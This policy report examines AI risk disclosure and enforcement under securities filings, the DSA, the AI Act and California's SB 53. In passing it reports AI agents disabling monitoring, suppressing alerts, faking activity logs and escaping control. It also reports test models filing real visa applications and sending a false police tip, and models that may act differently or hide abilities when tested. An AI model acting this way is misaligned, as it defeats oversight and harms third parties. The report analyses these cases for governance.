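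| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Comparing incidents with a company's filings can show which types of risk it has disclosed to investors. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

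Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws. They did so for only 2% (4 of 169 incidents) of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the information people rely on, and concentration of power. Disclosure of most other harms has improved since ChatGPT's release, but companies still did not disclose the relevant risk for 96% of social system harms from 2024 onwards.

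Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because some companies write longer lists of risks. They randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. If the length of the lists explained the pattern, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for about 29% of social system harms, but they had done so for only 1%. The gap also appeared within individual companies. Microsoft, for example, had warned of 60% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

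The study's explanation is that no particular person can make the company pay for these harms. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain, sue or leave. Disinformation harms the public at large, so it rarely gives any one person a claim, and a harm that costs the company nothing isn't a risk to its investors. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the study looked at disclosures and not costs, so it can't rule out that some of these harms were expensive and companies failed to mention them.

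Other limits affect how an election authority should use the study. The category of social system harms covers much more than elections, and the databases depend on press coverage. The matching is generous, because a filing counts if it mentions the right type of risk, even if only in general terms. The sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

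Securities filings exist to serve investors, so the 2% figure shows what to expect from a disclosure rule that covers only risks to the company. It doesn't measure how well SB 53, the AI Act or any other frontier AI law works. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could make these harms matter to investors by fining companies for them. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for very large platforms.

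### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they pose to civic discourse and electoral processes, and take steps to reduce them.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a company under the main duties | Number of users | The model's capabilities, which the law presumes from training compute | Training compute and revenue |
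| Risks to elections | Companies must assess them | Signatories must assess harmful manipulation and consider wider risks to democracy | Not covered |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Independent evaluators, or a justification for using none | Developers describe any they use |
| What the public receives | Reports on the risk assessment and the audit, with redactions | A summary, if necessary | Safety framework and system card |
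| Researchers' access to data | Vetted researchers can request internal data | No general right | None |

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. They read the AI Act as counting a risk as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones, which may exclude a chatbot's political slant. The DSA has no such requirement, so a platform has to consider the slant of any AI feature it offers, however simple the model.

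Tsirtsis and colleagues are less optimistic. They doubt that the AI Act treats biased editing as a systemic risk, and they think the DSA doesn't protect people from it adequately either. Enforcement has been slow. Researchers depend on platforms' cooperation to exercise their rights to data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

The DSA helps election authorities most with covert campaigns. Researchers can ask a platform how many people saw posts from a network of fake accounts, which the developer of the model that wrote them can't know. Combining the two companies' records would show both who produced the posts and how widely they spread.

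The DSA helps less with private chatbot conversations. If a chatbot is part of a very large platform, the platform has to include it in its risk assessment. Under the AI Act's preamble, this is usually presumed to satisfy that Act's corresponding duties as well. A separate chatbot comes under the DSA only if it also counts as a platform or search engine. If it doesn't, researchers have no right under the DSA to ask its developer for data. They have to recruit users willing to let researchers send questions through their accounts, as the Princeton team did.

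## Checking whether a disclosure is true and complete

Researchers who have no right to a developer's data can still check much of what it publishes. The easiest check requires only the published documents and takes an afternoon. Testing the model takes more work, and only officials can compel a developer to answer questions. In an audit, a team of outsiders examines the company's own records.

### Comparing the documents

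The easiest first check is to compare a developer's disclosures with the statute. SB 53 lists ten topics for a safety framework, and seven items and four summaries that a large developer must publish with a new model. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if one is missing. But a vague sentence is enough to cover most of them, so this check mainly finds careless omissions.

Readers can find more by comparing the system card with the framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises in their frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this comparison within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework therefore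 required special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had tried to clarify this in the system card. Its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed. (The tests were proxies, since OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.)

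The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The comparison was enough to find a possible breach, because anyone can read the framework, but not to prove one, because only OpenAI had run and judged the tests for autonomy. If the system card changed the rule instead of clarifying it, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer could avoid such disputes by giving its framework to someone who didn't write it and asking which safeguards a High rating would trigger.

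A reader should also compare the framework with its earlier versions, because Zhu's study found that developers' changelogs leave out many changes. A promise dropped from the framework may explain why a new system card no longer reports on a particular danger.

### Comparing claims with outside tests

A developer's documents can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the model. Finding such errors requires testing by someone other than the developer, such as AISI's simulations of unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

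Anyone with access to a released model can run some tests. For *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. They rewrote each item in several ways meant to keep the harmful request the same, such as changing the wording or placing it in a simulated workplace. A model that responds safely to four out of five versions of an item scores 80 out of 100 on average but zero on its worst case. Across 18 models, scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the team counted only the worst result for each item.

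Part of this fall is arithmetic, because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average. The worst case is still the better guide to deliberate misuse, since an attacker can keep trying until one wording works. Emmerson and colleagues point out that developers usually choose their benchmarks and scoring methods internally. A reader who finds only an average in a system card should ask the company for the worst case.

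The index's results are least certain for harmful manipulation, the risk that matters most to elections. A human rater found that 83% of the sampled rewrites tested the same harm as the original, and the share was lowest for manipulation. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked companies, did much of the scoring, though their scores agreed with human graders' about as well as the humans' agreed with each other.

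Outsiders can't test a model that a developer keeps to itself. Evaluators the company invites in may see much more, but non-disclosure agreements can prevent them from telling anyone, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. When a system card mentions an outside evaluator, it is worth checking whether the evaluator has published its own account.

### What officials can demand

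SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. For example, if a company's tests showed that its model could attack a power grid unaided, the company could not announce that the model posed no such risk.

The act excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere claim that nobody had checked could therefore still break the law. The act has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. In the Midas dispute, if OpenAI reasonably misread its own rules, the exception might protect its public claim that it had complied, but not a failure to apply safeguards it had promised.

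Legislators added the exception late in the bill's passage and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists both among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that repeats a false sentence in three system cards might face a maximum penalty of $1 million or $3 million.

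Banning false statements may also encourage silence. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that companies now have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Companies must still publish the required summaries, so the effect would be strongest on interviews and voluntary posts.

SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to test a model, but the EU's AI Act does. Under Article 91, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any other information the Commission needs to judge compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information requested and a deadline, and must warn of possible fines.

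If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through its programming interface or source code. For example, if an official doubted a claim that a model had failed to break into a simulated power station, they could ask for the full transcripts and then repeat the test. The Commission can require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request, answers misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation risks the AI Act's maximum fine.

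New York is building some capacity of this kind. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT, the state's new oversight office, review companies' frameworks. If developers don't have to give the centre unreleased models, it can test only what customers can already use.

### Audits and who pays for them

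An auditor can examine records that other outsiders never see, such as release review minutes or test logs. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom signed two further bills in 2026 to strengthen AI safeguards, so developers should check whether either affects auditing.

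In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, so presumably it also chooses and pays the firm. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Large platforms in the EU also pay for the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires, but that law limits the conflict of interest. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. A stronger remedy would be for the state to assign the auditor and bill the developer.

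Even a fully independent compliance audit checks only whether a company kept its promises, not whether they were adequate. Suppose a framework promises one day of hacking tests before each release. An auditor who finds records of that day's tests would pass the company, even if a second day of testing would have shown that the model could break into a water utility. A company that promised four weeks and stopped after three would fail, although it would know far more about its model. Companies can therefore do better in audits by promising less, unless the auditor also has to judge the framework itself. An election authority may learn nothing from either audit, because the state laws only require frameworks to cover catastrophic risk.

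### Why an honest report can still mislead

A developer can report every result truthfully and still give a false picture of the danger if its tests cover the wrong things. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and social bias. A Gemini model sorted the questions by the abilities and tendencies that the Code of Practice lists for developers to consider, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The team then identified the questions relevant to each of the Code's four risks.

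| Risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the most dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving people |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading human oversight |

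The 88.2% for harmful manipulation is less reassuring than it looks, because almost all of it comes from questions about whether a model makes things up or shows social bias. Most of the questions about making things up are exam questions, and the study counts any wrong answer as a fabrication. A model could answer all of them correctly and still be very good at talking voters into false beliefs. The loss-of-control figure has a similar problem, because 813 of the 844 questions concern misalignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. Some questions also count under more than one heading, so the shares may be too high.

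Prandi and colleagues' figures mean that a utility can learn almost nothing about hacking from a system card's scores on familiar general benchmarks. They don't show that only 0.8% of a developer's safety testing concerns cyberattacks, because the study left out coding benchmarks and the specialised hacking and weapons tests that developers and government institutes also run.

Even a well-chosen test may mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. The model may behave more cautiously than it would with real users, or show less ability than it has. The developer would then report its results accurately and still be wrong about how the model will behave after release. A developer should therefore explain how it looked for this problem, and readers should compare test results with accounts of how the model behaves in real use.

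Developers also don't always know what their own agents have done, as the Hugging Face attack showed. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general quoted press reports that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests.

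If an agent has turned off the alerts, the staff who write a confidential summary for OES may sincerely describe the monitoring as effective. SB 53's good-faith exception could protect that statement, and it does little to encourage a company to check more carefully. The requirement that a statement be reasonable helps somewhat, because a court could ask whether the company had tested its monitors before calling them effective.

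OpenAI itself has since called for California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would then find it harder to claim they didn't know about such behaviour, and auditors and investigators would have records to check.

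### Which insiders the law protects

Employees can reveal problems that their company left out of its documents or never passed on to the people who wrote them. California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee", which it defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

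Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or OES. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it a monthly update, and inform officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

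Other people have much weaker protection:

| Person | Reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Reports a breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents | SB 53 protects them | SB 53 protects them |
| Any other employee | No protection under SB 53 | California's older whistleblower law protects them |
| Contractor | No protection under SB 53 | No protection under SB 53 |
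| Outside evaluator | No protection under SB 53, and a contract may forbid it | Same |

Suppose an engineer on a product team notices that a model can get into hospital networks and shut down equipment by itself. If the company has broken no law, the engineer can't rely on SB 53 for protection when warning the state. The safest course may be to tell a colleague the act covers, who can then report it. An employee who discovers that the company has secretly told its chatbot to favour a political party is protected, whatever their job, only if the instruction breaks some other law, because harm to an election isn't a catastrophic risk under the act.

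Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. Transformer particularly criticises legislators' last-minute decision to cut protection for outside evaluators. These organisations are among the best placed to judge a model, and employees who speak up may end their careers. The law doesn't protect evaluators even when they take their concerns to the company's own board.

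The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes removing contractors from the bill as another change made to address opponents' concerns. It still lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of the narrower bill, but warns that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The sponsors may have accepted weaker protection to get the bill passed. A narrow definition also makes it easier for a company to know which workers it must inform of their rights, but it leaves out many of the people who build the models and are likely to notice problems first.

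From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. It should give the first indication of whether people are using these protections.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first information requests within a month of gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered models' safety and security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance.

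The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about certain AI systems without penalty. Under the stricter rules for general-purpose models, failing to answer can itself lead to a fine. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November.

No penalty under California's SB 53 appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's allegation. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the act, according to Mission Local. METR reported on 26 August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI, but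 it doesn't settle whether the attack materially increased catastrophic risk.

Attorney General Rob Bonta instead turned to older laws. He opened a formal investigation of the attack in September, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a wider demand for information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and risks. On 16 November he sued. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. (The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still play a part in the case.)

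Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business conduct in general, so the state doesn't have to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk. Bonta is also asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty.

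OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

Investigators elsewhere in the United States are asking similar questions. In their 3 August letter, the 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and of earlier warning signs, and not to punish whistleblowers. The Federal Trade Commission is conducting an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, according to a Reuters report cited in Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*.

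These powers depend on the company handing over what officials ask for. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce internal test records that SB 53 doesn't require it to publish.

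## What recipients can do with what is disclosed

California's lawsuit relies partly on records that the state had to demand. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to send incident reports to OES, but it lets officials decide almost everything that happens to the reports afterwards.

### After an incident report reaches the state

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and makes a dozen people ill by raising the chlorine dose in a water utility's treatment system. This is a critical safety incident because a loss of control has caused bodily injury. Once the developer reports it, OES must review the report, but no further action is required. Under the text passed by the California Legislature, OES or the Attorney General may send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before sending it, they must "strongly consider"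 risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the act doesn't expressly require them to consider the danger of not sharing it.

The utility knows that its water made people ill, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible, and the act doesn't require anyone to tell it. Other utilities with the same equipment may hear nothing, because most are local bodies or private companies and so aren't on the list of recipients. Counties run California's elections, and county registrars aren't on the list either because they aren't state agencies. OES could, however, send a report to the Secretary of State and ask that office to warn the counties.

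Officials probably have more freedom to share information than the list of recipients suggests. The exemption from the public records law lets OES refuse a request for the report, but it doesn't stop OES from giving warnings on its own initiative. OES could tell utilities to disconnect a certain controller without handing over the report or naming the developer. A cautious lawyer might still argue that by naming four recipients, the legislature meant to exclude all others. The legislature could settle the matter by requiring OES to warn anyone it can identify as being at risk, and limiting the warning to what they need to protect themselves.

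Internal-use summaries are harder to pass on because the clause on sharing, which covers incident reports and employees' reports, doesn't mention them. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could break into electrical substations, OES would have no express power to send it even to the state's energy regulators.

For now, affected organisations mostly depend on the developer to tell them about incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. Another model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. The false tip was sent in July, but Anthropic didn't detect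 it until late September, and the police learned about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so even a strict duty to warn would have shortened it only slightly.

### Secrecy and the yearly report

The legislature says these reports are secret because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. An account of the chlorine attack might do both until other utilities had secured their equipment. Hoefer gives a longer-lasting reason, which is that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps people prevent the next incident but is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's case draws partly on the company's own disclosures, which gives developers' lawyers a new reason for caution.

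*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. If a safe harbour protected the underlying facts, a company could escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it. A safer design would stop the state from using the report as evidence but let investigators demand the logs behind it.

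Because of this secrecy, the public has to rely on the anonymised, aggregated account that OES must produce every year from January 2027. The first may contain very little. OES has already said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, and Fischer and Presta found no breakout that clearly met it. OES could therefore truthfully report no critical safety incidents for a period in which, according to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

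With only a handful of reports, OES would struggle to publish useful details without identifying the companies involved. If it received four and wrote that one of the incidents injured patients at a hospital, anyone who follows the news could probably name the company, because so few companies train frontier models. If it left out the hospital, readers would learn little more than the number of reports. The federal agency that runs Medicare withholds counts below 11 to avoid identifying patients, and under that rule OES could not publish even that number. Pooling reports with New York and Illinois would hardly help, because one incident would often produce a report in each state. NASA can publish anonymous accounts of aviation near misses because it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots and other aviation workers.

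California could make its yearly reports more useful by collecting data on more incidents. Three federal agencies took a broader approach in voluntary guidance published in October. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent's significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also defines near misses. Counting both could show which safeguards keep failing. Alternatively, because companies have a weaker claim to anonymity than patients, the legislature could drop the anonymity requirement and let OES publish a short account of each incident, with the developer's name, after about six months.

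### When disclosure has changed conduct elsewhere

Some of the best evidence comes from American mines. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records, which were already public elsewhere, in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners had no such duty. Citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the registered owners' mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity fell too. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the study covered 151 registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections can't explain the drop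 in citations.

The rule probably worked by putting the records in front of investors. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* says companies must report injuries and citations every quarter and make a separate filing for certain events, such as an imminent danger order, in which an inspector tells a company to withdraw miners at once. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, linked the disclosure of such an order to an average fall of 0.39% in the company's value, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion. Some of the improvement may have come instead from extra pressure on other listed companies after an explosion killed 29 people at a listed company's mine, three months before Congress passed the rule.

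Disclosure by factories has a longer record. A 1986 law made American plants report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade. James Hamilton's 1995 study found that publicly traded companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the data. Companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported releases more than others in their industry. However, there was no comparable group of plants exempt from reporting, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decline in releases the law caused. The companies also supplied the figures themselves, and researchers later found that reported releases of lead and nitric acid had fallen further than they could confirm with pollution monitors.

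Outsiders can also produce the figures. In 2017 researchers tested how accurately face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified people's gender, and found that all three did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the first results were public. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so the comparison can't show how much they had improved without publicity. The audited companies may also have tuned their products to a test they now knew about.

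Cybersecurity warnings to investors are a less encouraging example. In 2011 the SEC advised listed companies to disclose the risk of cyberattacks. Li, No and Wang found in 2018 that companies mentioning this risk before the advice were more likely to report an attack later. After the advice, the mere presence of a warning no longer predicted attacks, apparently because low-risk companies had added one too.

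| Disclosure | What readers could compare | Who could act | What a bad result cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Citations and injuries | Investors and managers | A lower share price |
| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical | Investors, neighbours and regulators | A lower share price and local protest |
| Face-analysis audits | Error rates on the same photographs | Customers and the companies' engineers | Looking worse than a rival |
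| Cybersecurity warnings | Very little, since most were general text | Investors, in theory | Almost nothing once every company gave one |

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. For it to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to present it clearly, and readers have to find it, understand it and use it well. Most readers don't complete all these steps, and they have to divide their attention among more documents with each new disclosure. Legislatures still keep ordering more because disclosure costs the government little and offends few people.

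Their examples mainly concern ordinary people dealing with mortgages, medical consent forms and terms of service. The argument is weaker for documents that specialists read, because a few expert readers are enough to move a share price or start a campaign against a factory. It still applies to a county election registrar who has no technical staff and receives a long system card a month before a vote.

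### How AI disclosure compares

AI developers' disclosures are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds and chooses most of its own tests. Mine owners have far less freedom to choose what counts as an injury. Even counts of AI incidents differ widely. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026.

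Some recipients can act directly on what they learn. A utility can disconnect a vulnerable machine, and the EU's AI Office can restrict a model. California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it on, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a developer to do anything. Election authorities can do the least. They can correct a false claim about voting, but they can't close a covert campaign's accounts or change how a chatbot answers.

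The direct cost to developers is small. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. Lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity can cost far more. Investors may also become more important. Anthropic filed in October for a planned stock market listing, and after the listing an alarming incident report could lower its share price, as safety orders did for mine owners. This pressure would probably be weaker for harm to elections, which companies rarely mention to investors as a risk.

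Disclosures about infrastructure risks have a fair chance of changing behavior if developers publish comparable results. Disclosures about election risks lack nearly all the conditions that helped disclosure change behavior in other fields.

### What followed the disclosures of 2026

Much of what governments and companies did after the summer's incidents might have happened even if developers had disclosed nothing. Hugging Face, for example, announced its breach five days before OpenAI's statement. Without that statement, though, investigators might have needed months to trace the attack and would have had no access to the agents' records.

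| What happened | What prompted it | Would it have happened without developers' disclosures? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training in August and September | Mainly what it found in its own systems | Probably, since the company already had the information |
| The Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry | Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack | Probably |
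| Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Perhaps, but it would have lacked a known culprit at first |
| The EU's AI Office opened an investigation | An account from OpenAI that it found insufficient | Less likely, or later |
| California sued OpenAI | The attack, OpenAI's own accounts and the state's demands for records | Possibly, but with a weaker case |
| Governor Newsom sought new safety laws | A series of attacks by AI agents | Probably, though with less detail about their causes |

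Reports required by law played little part in the public reaction. GovAI writes that people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, public statements by AI firms, government evaluators, and the companies that agents had breached.

OpenAI also changed how it discloses incidents. On 16 September it published a framework promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Six days earlier it had told Australia about the Medicare breach, after a long delay for which it apologised. The timing suggests that criticism of late disclosure played a part, though OpenAI had been under pressure since July. That criticism was an effect of disclosure, because people could complain about the delay only after learning of the breach.

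California's response went furthest. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that required outside audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to introduce both, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. He also asked them how to make companies report more losses of control. SB 53 influenced that request mainly through what it left out, because its high reporting threshold had become an argument for changing the law.

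Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the recommendations the governor released on 18 November. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, and could limit the use of AI to design more capable AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

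The emergency power would let officials act on a warning they receive. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the state could order a model stopped if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

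None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The proposals CalMatters lists do not include a duty to warn affected utilities or any disclosure about elections.

A British inquiry suggests that the incidents could have produced a similar agenda without a disclosure law. On the same day as Newsom's announcement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that British regulation lacked, among other things, mandatory incident reporting, independent verification and a power to stop dangerous systems. Britain has no equivalent of SB 53, but British legislators had seen the same news. Developers' disclosures mostly added detail about how the agents had escaped and which safeguards had failed, which lawmakers need to write rules that address the problem.

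None of the responses in the table concerned elections, although OpenAI described Russian and Iranian influence operations during the same months. An agent breaking into a named company is easier to investigate than an influence campaign whose effect on voters nobody can measure.

### Burden, trade secrets and free speech

Companies object that disclosure rules cost too much, but this is a weak objection to SB 53's heavier duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even ten compliance specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost the smallest of these companies about 1% of its revenue. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a concern about smaller businesses from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association. He told a Washington panel on 1 December that inconsistent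 state rules burden those businesses most and might drive some services out of a state.

Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, claims there is no evidence that AI companies can't comply with existing laws. Butler runs a privacy group that campaigns for state regulation. Even companies that can comply may find the cost excessive. The fall in productivity at American mines suggests that changes in behaviour may cost more than paperwork. If a developer delays a release because it would have to publish an alarming test result, the delay could cost far more than writing the report, though the law is partly intended to cause such delays.

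Trade secrets are a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. Rivals gain little from a count of security incidents, but they could learn much more from the amount of computing a company uses to automate its own research, which California's experts want developers to disclose. A company could give the exact figure to the state and publish only a broad range, such as 10% to 25% of its total computing. Outsiders could then follow the trend without learning much about the company's plans.

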